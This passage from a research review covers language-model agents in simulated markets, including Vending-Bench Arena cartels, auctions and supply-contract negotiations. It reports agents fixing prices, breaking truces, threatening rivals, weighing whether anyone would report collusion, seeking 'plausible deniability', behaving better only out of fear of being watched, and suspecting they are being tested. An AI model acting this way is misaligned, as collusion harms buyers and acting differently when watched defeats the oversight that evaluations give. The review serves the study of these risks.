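Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile, whereas Lee finds no general effect of mixing models. Their conclusions differ partly because they use different baselines. Keppo and colleagues compare each mixed pair with two patient, fully informed agents, while Lee compares a mixed market with the average of markets in which every seller uses the same one of its models. By Lee's method, differences in patience hardly affected prices for the DeepSeek agents, whose mixed pair charged 1.62 against an average of 1.64.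 Mixing raised prices for the GPT-5-mini agents, whose mixed pair charged 2.00 against an average of 1.68.

The experiments also differed in what they varied. A short-sighted goal gives a seller a reason to charge less, and missing information may do the same. A different vendor's model may tend to charge either more or less. When Keppo and colleagues changed only the size of the model, the price barely changed. Lee also cites a quantity-setting experiment in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

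Two further differences make the results hard to compare directly. Lee's mixed markets had four sellers instead of two. Keppo and colleagues also stopped a run once its prices had agreed for 100 rounds. Lee rejected this kind of rule after a pilot showed that it would cut off late price changes in some models more than in others.

Variety among sellers is therefore a poor safeguard for buyers by itself. Prices fall when it brings in a seller that tends to charge less and keeps doing so after the others have stopped changing their prices. A short-sighted seller or a persistent undercutter can do this, and has more effect when there are many other sellers. A different brand or size of model lowers prices only if it behaves this way, and a model that starts with a high price can raise them.

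None of these experiments let sellers choose their own agents, so we still don't know how many would choose an agent that leads rather than one that follows.

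## What changes when rival sellers can message each other?

The agents described so far could influence one another only through prices. Reaching a common price that way can be slow, and in Keppo and colleagues' markets, groups of five agents never reached one. A seller that can send messages can propose a price to its rivals directly.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which groups of three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, the agents began colluding almost at once, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. In round 1 of one game, an agent proposed both holding prices and dividing up the market. It told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches.

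The researchers then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by using a public price board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone are weak evidence of it. If sellers offer similar goods and have the same costs, their prices also match in a fully competitive market, at a level close to cost. Collusion would keep prices above that level, but Anthropic reports no prices or profits. It also doesn't name the model or say how many games it ran, how long they lasted or whether the agents kept to their price floors.

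A public price board is plausibly enough for sellers to keep prices high without messages. A seller gains from a price cut only until its rivals respond, and the board lets them respond immediately. Messages seem to speed up coordination and may let larger groups agree. They also change the legal position, because a price floor settled in private messages is an agreement, while matching prices from a public board may not be.

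Anthropic links the collusion to how alike its agents are, since copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. But similarity does not always help them cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating but all lose if everyone cheats, its agents all cheated at the same time even though they could talk. Models from different companies have also formed cartels.

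### Vending-Bench Arena

Most of the evidence on such mixed groups comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents on long tasks. In the single-seller test of its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets 500 dollars and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a two-dollar daily fee. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. According to the prompt, the agent will be "judged solely" on its bank balance at the end of the year.

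Vending-Bench Arena puts several such agents at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each is scored on its own balance. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so a small price cut can win most of a rival's sales. A high price is therefore profitable only if rivals also charge one. Claude Opus 4.8 priced its Coke well above its competitors' and would not lower the price even when sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning".

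The table follows the Arena results through 2026.

| Month | Models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 organised a cartel with all three rivals |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | In five games, Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 never did |
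| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | No collusion in four games |

Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, reports that the February cartel set prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Opus 4.6 wrote afterwards that its price coordination had worked. Two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, also formed cartels.

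Opus 4.8 did so less often, but sometimes just as deliberately. In one case it considered whether anyone would report it for collusion and decided that the simulation allowed sellers to coordinate prices by message. It then accepted a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. A few steps later it wrote that "the collusion held perfectly".

Five games are too few to establish how much more inclined Fable 5 was to collude, so the company ran 24 more in a different, internal business simulation. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to propose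 a deal. The number of emails does not fully account for the difference, because the share of messages about coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5.

The trend has not been steady. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times across four games in September, and it joined no cartel in any of them. Its predecessor had joined a cartel in all six of its games. If the two models had been equally inclined to collude, a split this clean would occur by chance about once in 210 times. The rivals had also changed, but the repeated refusals suggest that much of the difference came from the model itself.

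Training may explain some of these swings. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) reports that when Anthropic developed Opus 4.8, it left out some training that "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Andon Labs thinks this training had made earlier models better at earning money and also more dishonest. Opus 4.8 fell for fraudulent suppliers far more often than Opus 4.7 did, which fits that account.

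### A truce that lasted until the first sale

The players in the July games were Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each agent used a human name and knew that its rivals were AI models, but not which ones. The agents could also write to a "management" address, which always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, but never acted.

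All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15 and promised they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

According to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the same report, Opus's water sales then fell to zero overnight. The next day Opus sent Sol an angry email accusing it of manipulation, but added that it would not complain to management, because Sol's move was competitive and not fraudulent. Opus then matched Sol's price of $2.14. Sol, which had broken the agreement first, complained to management that Opus was now breaking it and asked for a fine or disqualification.

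A simplified example shows Sol's incentive. Suppose the three machines together sell 30 bottles a day, buyers always choose the lowest price, and sellers with the same price split sales equally.

| Prices | Sol's daily profit | Opus's | Kimi's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at $2.15 | $6.50 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| Sol at $2.14, the others at $2.15 | $19.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Sol and Opus at $2.14, Kimi at $2.15 | $9.60 | $9.60 | 0 |
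| All at $2.14 | $6.40 | $6.40 | $6.40 |
| All at $1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Sol cuts its price by one cent, to $2.14, it earns an extra $12.70 on the first day. If Opus then matches the cut and Kimi does not, Sol still earns more than it did under the truce. If both rivals match it from the second day and all three stay at $2.14, Sol earns ten cents a day less than under the truce, so it would take 127 days to lose what it gained on the first. Matching a cut therefore protects a rival's sales but barely punishes the seller that broke the truce. If all three sold at cost for two days instead, Sol would lose $13.00, slightly more than it had gained.

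### Why an agreement helps both the cartel and the cheater

Many different prices can be stable in a repeated game, so sellers who want to collude have to settle on one. Without messages, they have to find it by trial and error, and a seller that raises its price first may lose sales while it waits for the others. With messages, one seller can propose a price for everyone to adopt on the same day, so none has to go first.

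The same number also helps a seller cheat. Before the truce, Sol would have had to guess its rivals' prices, but afterwards it knew that $2.14 was the highest price that would undercut them both. If the truce also led the rivals to raise their prices, Sol could earn more from each customer it took from them.

Rivals learn little from a seller's promise to keep to the price floor. Sol was better off if its rivals charged $2.15, whether it planned to match that price or undercut it, so an honest seller and a cheater would send the same email. Rivals have reason to believe the promise only if they know the sender would lose by breaking it.

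Agents that can message each other can threaten rivals to keep prices up. When a rival undercut the agreed prices, Opus 4.8 warned that in a price war it and a third agent had "far deeper reserves" and that the rival "would bleed out first". It offered to keep its own prices up if the rival restored the old ones. Opus 4.8 was stating a reward-punishment strategy explicitly, whereas agents that see only prices have to infer such a strategy from what the others do. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 made such threats frequently. The threats have some force because an agent that cannot pay its daily fee in this game is eventually shut down.

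Messages can also weaken such a threat. A price war costs the punishing sellers money too, so once it starts, every seller has a reason to negotiate a new truce. If that truce is likely to come quickly, the threat of a price war deters cheating less.

Someone outside the market could also enforce the promise, but human cartels cannot ask a court to do so, and the Arena's management ignored Sol's complaint. Trade between the agents might also enforce it. Fable 5 planned to make one competitor a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Such a supplier can cut off a customer that breaks the agreement without lowering its own prices.

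Reputation offers less protection than it would among human traders. Agents in one Arena game face the same rivals all year, so they can remember who cheated, but a model that starts a new game under a new name leaves its record behind. Anthropic says more broadly that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose" and "no colleague who remembers them".

Every promise is weaker at the end of the year, because no rival can punish a price cut made on the last day. Unsold stock also counts for nothing in the final score, so a seller with a full machine has another reason to cut prices then.

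### Did the cartels pay?

Several news reports make collusion look more profitable than the results show. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in the single-seller test, where it had no rivals to collude with. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes that balance to a year of competing, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) presents it as the top result of the July contest. In the Arena itself, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Sol won with about $7,400, and Kimi K3 had about $3,200.

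| Model | Arena balance | Single-seller balance | Arena as a share of single-seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | $9,619 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | $11,182 | 63% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | $14,428 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | $9,235 | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | $10,537 | 75% |

The model that joined a cartel in every game kept the smallest share of its solo earnings, and the model that repeatedly refused kept the largest. The three September sellers, who did not collude, finished with about one and a half times as much in total as the July sellers. These results don't prove that collusion lost money, because the two groups faced different rivals and a final balance also depends on what an agent pays for stock and how many refunds it gives. Even when each ran a machine alone, GPT-6 Sol earned one and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol.

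Fable 5's results don't suggest that cartels are profitable either. It started every cartel in the June games and finished behind both of its rivals. An agent that keeps to its own price floor while others undercut it is in the position of the leaders in Lee's price-only markets, which earned less than their followers.

Measuring how much sellers gain from a cartel would require running the same models in the same market with and without private messages, then comparing prices and profits. Anthropic ran both versions of its game but published no such comparison.

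### Would these agents form cartels in a real market?

The Arena's prompt gives agents a single goal and a strong reason to pursue it. Real firms would presumably also tell a pricing agent to obey the law, and might not want it to email competitors at all. The goal alone does not produce cartels, because GPT-5.5 and the three September models played for the same score without joining any. But the agents that formed nine cartels in twelve runs were under heavy pressure to earn, so a firm with a different prompt should not expect the same rate.

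The agents' awareness that they are in a simulation is harder to correct for. A model that thinks nobody will be hurt may collude more readily than it would in a real shop. Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing price fixing as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation.

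Awareness can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. Opus 4.8 turned down one offer to raise prices together because it was "risky and probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thinks such refusals came more from fear of punishment than from ethics. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. The two refusals look the same in a count of cartels, but a model that refuses out of fear might collude when it expects nobody to be watching.

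Newer models may recognize the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the single-seller test, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a set price sensitivity, reference price and base level of sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that customer complaints were test questions. It also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it finished twelfth. A model this suspicious might refuse to join a cartel because it suspects a trap, so a low count in future Arena games will be harder to interpret than the high counts of June and July 2026.

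## Do agents overbid, underbid or collude in repeated auctions?

In the posted-price markets described so far, a seller sets a price and waits for customers. An auction adds rules for who trades, what the winner pays and when bidding stops, and each rule gives agents another way to go wrong.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If two bidders know what an item is worth to them, competition pushes their bids up to that value, and winning with a higher bid loses money. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder does best by bidding exactly its value, whatever the others do. If it bids higher, it loses money when it wins and the second-highest bid is also above its value. An ascending clock auction uses the same payment rule but gives bidders a simpler choice. As *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes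 it, the price rises in fixed steps and each bidder decides only whether to stay in. The last one left pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out.

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens when a bid reaches an ask. Sellers may undercut one another down to cost, buyers may outbid one another up to what the item is worth to them, or both sides may hold out until the auction ends. In a procurement auction, one buyer collects offers from competing sellers and takes the best. A bidding spiral there is a price war, with offers falling to cost or below.

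### Bids below value

Fish and colleagues tested the first-price format in March 2024, using GPT-4 agents much like their pricing agents. Two agents bid for an item in each of 300 rounds. The item was always worth the same known amount, *v*, to both agents. After each round the loser learned the winning bid, and the winner learned the lowest bid that would have won. Google introduced this kind of feedback when it moved its advertising auctions to first-price rules. In equilibrium both agents bid *v* and earn nothing.

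The researchers again compared two prompts that differed in one remark, running each 12 times. The first included the reminder that "lower bids will lead to lower payments and thus higher profits", and the second that "higher bids will make you more likely to win the auction". With the first, agents often bid well below *v* and earned 0.115*v* each per round. With the second, they bid close to *v* and earned 0.006*v*. The auctioneer receives *v* minus the two bidders' profits, which came to about 0.77*v* a round with the first prompt and 0.99*v* with the second. The second remark was therefore enough to restore competition in the auction, whereas GPT-4's prices had stayed above the competitive level with both pricing prompts.

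When bids are low, an agent could win every round and nearly double its profit by offering slightly more than 0.77*v*, until its rival reacted. If the rival then bid *v* forever, the higher bid would benefit only an agent with a discount factor below about 0.5. Patient bidders could therefore sustain low bids by threatening to retaliate. As in the pricing experiment, however, Fish and colleagues did not test whether a rival would retaliate.

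In Yao, Chen and Zhang's *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents moved from equilibrium bids to lower bids that benefited both, but most of the strategy came from the prompt. Two Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource such as network capacity. Each receives a share in proportion to its bid and pays the bid in full. The whole resource is worth 2 to either agent, so in equilibrium each bids 0.5, receives half and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still receives half but earns 0.9.

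Agents told to consider only the current round ended at the equilibrium. Agents told to maximize total profit over all rounds, with no suggested strategy, changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on their starting bids. Agents given the cooperative prompt were told that everyone would benefit if both sides bid lower. They were instructed to aim for low bids, match a rival that bid low and punish one that exploited them, and the prompt suggested signalling with a bid well below equilibrium. In three runs of ten rounds each, their bids fell and profits settled at the joint maximum.

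The agents still had to choose their own numbers, and one was more lenient than its instructions. It had bid 0.1 against a rival's 0.2, and it stayed at 0.1 because it was already earning 0.57 instead of 0.50. It had no information that the rival was earning 1.13. The experiment shows that agents can carry out a reward-punishment strategy they are given, but not that they would develop one on their own.

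### Stand-offs and price floors in double auctions

High asks in a double auction suggest collusion only if agents that don't collude would have reached the competitive price. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, tested whether language model agents reach that price. They repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, in which human traders reached the competitive price within a few rounds. Each of the 11 buyers and 11 sellers knew only its own price limit, which was between $0.75 and $3.25. Six trades a round at about $2.00 would realise all the possible gains. Up to 300 times a round, a randomly chosen agent could improve on the best offer from its own side or accept the best one from the other side. The agents could not send messages. Each model had ten runs of five rounds.

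| Traders | Trades per round | Share of possible gains | Price in round 5 | Typical distance from $2.00 in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 53% | $1.82 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3 | 70% | $2.24 | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.8 | 87% | $2.13 | 12% |
| People (1962) | 5.6 | – | $2.03 | 3.5% |

The GPT-5.4 agents mostly improved the best offer one cent at a time and traded only when the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. Closing a gap of one dollar this way takes at least 100 of the 300 turns, so rounds ended before the agents had made all the profitable trades, though more time might have helped. Gemini agents accepted gaps of around 50 cents and traded more often, but at prices that varied widely. The smallest model came closest to the human result, but the experiment was not designed to test the effect of model size.

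From round 2 on, Gemini's average price was 9% to 13% above the competitive level, without messages or any sign of an agreement. Struski and colleagues therefore warn against treating a high price in such a market as proof of collusion. They add that one-cent price cuts are ambiguous too, because their agents made them constantly.

The warning applies to *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), which counts one-cent cuts in a stalled market as a possible signal between sellers. In this market, five sellers with a cost of $80 a lot face five buyers who value a lot at $100. Each agent can trade one lot a round for 30 rounds, at the midpoint between the matched bid and ask. All agents in the sessions below ran on GPT-4.1. The last column is a rough estimate from the other two.

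| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Trades, out of 150 possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | about 80 |
| Messages between sellers | $90.52 | $451 | about 40 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | about 60 |
| Messages, with pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 | about 25 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 | about 30 |

Sellers that could send messages asked for higher prices, and those prices became more alike over time. A second model also found more coordination in their private reasoning. However, these sellers seem to have lost so many trades that they earned less in total than sellers without messages. With only ten sessions per condition, the two groups' uncertainty ranges overlap for both price and profit.

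Agrawal and colleagues take $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost of $80 and the buyers' value of $100. But with five buyers and five sellers, every price in that range balances supply and demand. If all ten agents offer $96, none can gain by changing its offer alone. At $96, sellers get most of the gains from each trade, which could result from hard bargaining as well as from collusion.

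The CEO's message is another complication because it said management tracked the average price of each seller's closed trades and would decommission sellers without healthy margins. That gave sellers a reason to hold out and trade less, whether or not they colluded. The overseer, by contrast, lowered prices. It read all the sellers' messages and, if it found clear collusion, limited each message to five characters. Some sellers then sent single symbols, such as a downward arrow.

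In another simulated exchange, models from every major developer set explicit price floors when given an optional chat channel. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds, again at the midpoint between bid and ask. The prompt told each agent that it was an execution algorithm, that its only goal was to maximise cumulative profit, and that risk checks were not its responsibility. It explained how to send messages but did not suggest coordinating. Sellers proposed minimum asks and took turns making the most profitable trades.

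OpenAI's o3 then rated the game logs for illegality on a scale up to 10. The share of games rated at least 7 was 75% for Grok 4, 71% for DeepSeek R1, 51% for o3 itself, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% for Claude Opus 4 and 19% for Grok 3 Beta. The ratings are based on what agents wrote and don't measure how much buyers lost. The number of games per model isn't given, and o3 was rating its own games as well as its competitors'.

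Blocking messages between sellers did not end the deals. In one game, a seller and a buyer repeatedly agreed that the seller would ask 40 and the buyer would bid 64. The lowest asks and highest bids are matched first, so the two could expect to trade with each other. These extreme offers were safe because the trade would happen at their midpoint, 52. Such a deal shuts out other traders but does not necessarily raise the price.

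### Raising a bid against nobody

Agents can also waste money by bidding against themselves. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) tested seven inexpensive language models and three rule-based programs in 242 games of a card game in which players collect sets of animals through auctions and trades. In one auction, DeepSeek v3.2 raised its own bid from 10 coins to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else bid. About three quarters of the bids by DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were raises of this kind, compared with 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

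The game's rules may explain some of these raises. Bidding continues until every bidder passes in the same round, so the leader keeps getting chances to bid. The auctioneer can also keep the card by paying the leading bidder its bid, so a bidder that stops at 10 may let the auctioneer keep a valuable card for 10 coins. The rule-based programs raised their own bids 59% to 67% of the time, and the best of them outranked six of the seven models. Müller and Müller caution that one cannot tell from a single case whether a model mistook its own bid for a rival's or valued the card highly.

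The results of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are better evidence of waste. Its average bid for a single card was 2.5 times the face value of the complete four-card set. High bids can be worthwhile late in the game, because the final score multiplies the total value of a player's sets by their number. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest player, also bid about 2.5 times face value late in the game, but only about a quarter of face value early. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite bid high from the start and scored 0.23 points per coin spent, compared with 1.77 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also bid more coins than it had in 1.2% of auctions.

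In a war of attrition, two players pay to wait until one gives up and the other takes the prize, so the loser pays too, as in the dollar auction. Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, ran this game with Google's small Gemma 3 model. The prize was worth 5, and waiting cost 2 in the first period and halved in cost each period after that. Games tended to end early, and in a notable share of them both players surrendered at the same time, so neither got the prize. After further training, simultaneous surrenders fell to zero.

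This game could not have shown a bidder paying more than the prize was worth, because the prize was worth 5 and each player's waiting costs total less than 4 however long the game lasts. The two players can still spend more than 5 between them, since their combined costs reach 6 after two periods.

### Sellers bidding for each customer

Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, built Bazaar, a market that resembles repeated procurement. In each round, 24 simulated customers each collect sealed offers from four sellers and choose the best combination of product and price. One seller is a language model, which must work out from its wins and losses what each customer wants. The other three are simple programs that start with a margin of $3 for each customer, add about $1 after a win and subtract about 50 cents after a loss, but never go below $1.

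A program that wins less than a third of a customer's rounds drifts towards its lowest price. As the language model wins more often, it must charge less to keep the customer. The rules forbid offers below cost, so price cuts cannot lead to losses.

Each row of the table averages ten runs of about 79 rounds. The last two columns compare the model with a seller that knew every customer's preferences and the rivals' actual offers.

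| Model | Rounds won | Profit per win | Profit missed on lost sales | Profit missed by pricing too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest effort | 68% | $2.39 | $2,678 | $3,628 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | $1.83 | $1,565 | $4,264 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 76% | $1.38 | $1,570 | $5,058 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 36% | $0.40 | $7,703 | $3,054 |

Opus 4.6 earned the most, $2,976, but this was only 32% of the possible profit. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 win customers it had been losing, but the model charged many of them less than they would have paid. Someone who saw only its low prices might suspect a price war, but the cause was the model's failure to detect that it could charge more.

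Some models offered the most basic product at cost, which earns nothing even if the offer wins. In 59% of the cases where Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this, it had explicitly decided to give up on the customer. Grok models more often made these offers as experiments. By round 40, Grok 4.1 was bidding for only 8 of the 24 customers.

Between rounds 31 and 40, half the customers changed which product features they valued, without announcement. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had learned fastest before the change, but long after it, their win rate with these customers was still 19 percentage points below its earlier peak. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered fully. The models that didn't recover had noticed their losses within a few rounds, but they settled on one new explanation and kept adjusting their offers based on it. In a real market, a seller that mistakes such a change for a rival's price cut could start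 a price war over a product its customers no longer want.

### Which rules lead to which failure?

Most of these experiments used a single auction format, and their models and prompts differed. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) allows a cleaner comparison because it tested the same five models in several formats. People tend to overbid in second-price auctions, but most of the models that missed the best bid underbid. A reasoning model bid almost exactly at equilibrium when bidders knew their own values. Presenting the choice as a rising clock price improved the bids of two of the three large models without extended reasoning.

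All five models overpaid when they had to estimate an item's value. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it happens because the bidder with the highest estimate usually wins, and that estimate is likely to be too high. The effect was stronger in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as it is with people.

| Rule | Failure | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Winner pays its own bid, value known | Bids below value | Auctioneer |
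| Winner pays its own bid, value uncertain | Bids above value | Winning bidder |
| Bid must meet ask before time runs out | Missed trades | Buyers and sellers |
| Same, with messages between sellers | Higher asks and price floors | Buyers, and sellers who miss trades |
| Bidding ends only when everyone passes at once | Raises without a rival | Winning bidder |
| Customer takes the best sealed offer | Needlessly low prices, abandoned customers | Sellers |

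The rules best explain the failures in the first two rows and the missed trades, which follow from the incentive or the time limit. They explain raises without a rival less well, because some models rarely made them under the same rule. None of these experiments clearly shows two language models bidding each other past the value of a prize. A dollar auction between two models would test this directly, since it sets no limit on what they can spend.

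## Do negotiating agents give too much away or fail to agree?

An auction's rules determine the winner and the price, but in a negotiation the two sides have to agree on a price themselves, and either can refuse. Each side has a reservation value, which is the worst price it would accept. Suppose a seller's goods cost $60 and a buyer would pay up to $100. Any price in between leaves both better off. The $40 difference is the surplus, and the price determines how they share it.

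Most experiments use alternating offers, where one side makes an offer and the other either accepts it or makes a counteroffer. Ariel Rubinstein worked out in 1982 how two patient, far-sighted bargainers would divide the surplus. Let *x* be the share that the first proposer can secure on its turn, and *y* the share that the other side can secure on its own turn. A proposer only has to leave the other side as much as waiting would be worth to it, so 1 − *x* = *δ*₂*y* and 1 − *y* = *δ*₁*x*, where *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ are their discount factors. Solving for *x* gives

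$$x = \frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}$$

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 53%. If the other side's discount factor is only 0.4, the first proposer gets 94%. In both cases the two sides agree in the first round, since both can foresee what would happen after a refusal.

Agents that concede out of habit can do much worse. Suppose a seller whose cost is $60 asks $110, the buyer offers $20, and the seller always splits the difference. The seller drops to $65. The buyer then raises its offer to $25, and the seller drops to $45, which is $15 below cost. Because the midpoint depends only on the last two offers, a buyer that starts low and barely moves can get the seller to offer a price below its own limit.

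Matching the other side's toughness can prevent a deal that both sides want. Suppose the seller asks $120, the buyer offers $40, and the seller then drops its price by $10. From then on, each side concedes 80% of what the other has just conceded, so the buyer adds $8, the seller takes off $6.40, and so on. These concessions never close more than $50 of the $80 gap, and the seller stalls near $92 and the buyer near $62. Either would gain by accepting the other's last offer, but if both wait for a bigger concession, they lose the whole $40 gain from a deal.

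### Bargaining over a supply contract

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents based on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes goods for $30 a unit, and a shop resells them for $60. If the two don't agree on a quantity and a total payment within ten rounds, both earn nothing. Only the shop knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The prompts included both sides' discount factors and an instruction to reject any contract that would lose the agent money.

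The shop's private information about demand can give it a reason to mislead the seller. If demand follows a bell curve, the best contract creates a surplus of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. A shop with high demand could pretend that demand is low, order only 40 units and pay the lower price meant for a shop with low demand. If the seller takes half the surplus, pretending earns the shop about $720 instead of $1,080. If the seller takes 85%, pretending earns it about $380 instead of $320. Pretending is therefore most useful to an impatient shop facing a patient seller. However, the agents playing shops with high demand pretended least often when they were impatient. On average, they pretended in about 14% of their turns.

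The table covers the 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. The last row contains older models.

| Models | Agreed | Rounds | Share of possible gains | Deals that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's best | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Lowest tier | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

Overall, the agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and realised 95.4% of the possible gains. They took almost three rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. At the discount factors in the prompts, delay and poor terms together reduced the possible gains by about a third. A real firm would lose far less, because a round takes only seconds. The agreement rate was high partly because the experiment gave the agents nobody else to trade with, so any profitable deal was better than none.

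Loss-making deals were about six times as common as failures to agree. They hardly affect the share of gains realised, because one side's loss is mostly the other side's profit. In 109 of 138 cases the shop had promised more than it could expect to earn, and in the other 29 the seller had accepted less than its costs. The shop's limit is harder to calculate because it depends on uncertain sales. GPT-4o-mini made such deals in 36% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20%. Neither reasons at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only lowest-tier model that does, made them in 3%. The other two were also the oldest models in the experiment, so their age may explain the difference instead.

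Patience affected the division of the surplus less than theory predicts. The shop got 40% when its equilibrium share was 13%, and 71% when its equilibrium share was 91%. The division also depended on the model. When models bargained with their own copies, the shop's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's.

A model's results against its own copy are a poor guide to how it will do against other models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got 91% as the buyer (the shop) against its own copy. The copy was probably a weak seller, since Qwen3-Max kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' best models. Single negotiations are also hard to predict. Patience, model tier, type of demand and who made the first offer together explained only 15% of the variation in the shop's share.

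### Broken budgets and sales below cost

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave agents limits that were easier to check. A buyer agent had a fixed budget, and a seller agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Nine models, all now old, bargained in both roles over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The budget ranged from 20% above the list price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Both agents had instructions to reject any deal beyond their limits.

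| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

GPT-4o-mini rarely exceeded its budget here, though it often accepted losses in Liang and Xu's experiment. An agent with a set budget only has to compare the price with it, while an agent running a shop with uncertain demand has to work out its limit first. A firm could avoid both overspending and losses by having ordinary software check each deal before the agent can accept it.

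With the lowest budget, no price could satisfy both sides, so the right move was to walk away. Some weaker buyers kept asking for discounts until the 30-round limit, even after the seller had stated its lowest price. Zhu and colleagues call this deadlock. It wasted time, but the buyers did not miss a good deal.

Some buyers with large budgets revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then accepted an offer above the list price. Buyers with more to spend also got smaller discounts, with a gap of almost nine percentage points between the lowest and highest budgets. Part of that gap is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the list price needs a discount to stay within budget.

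### Does the weaker side notice?

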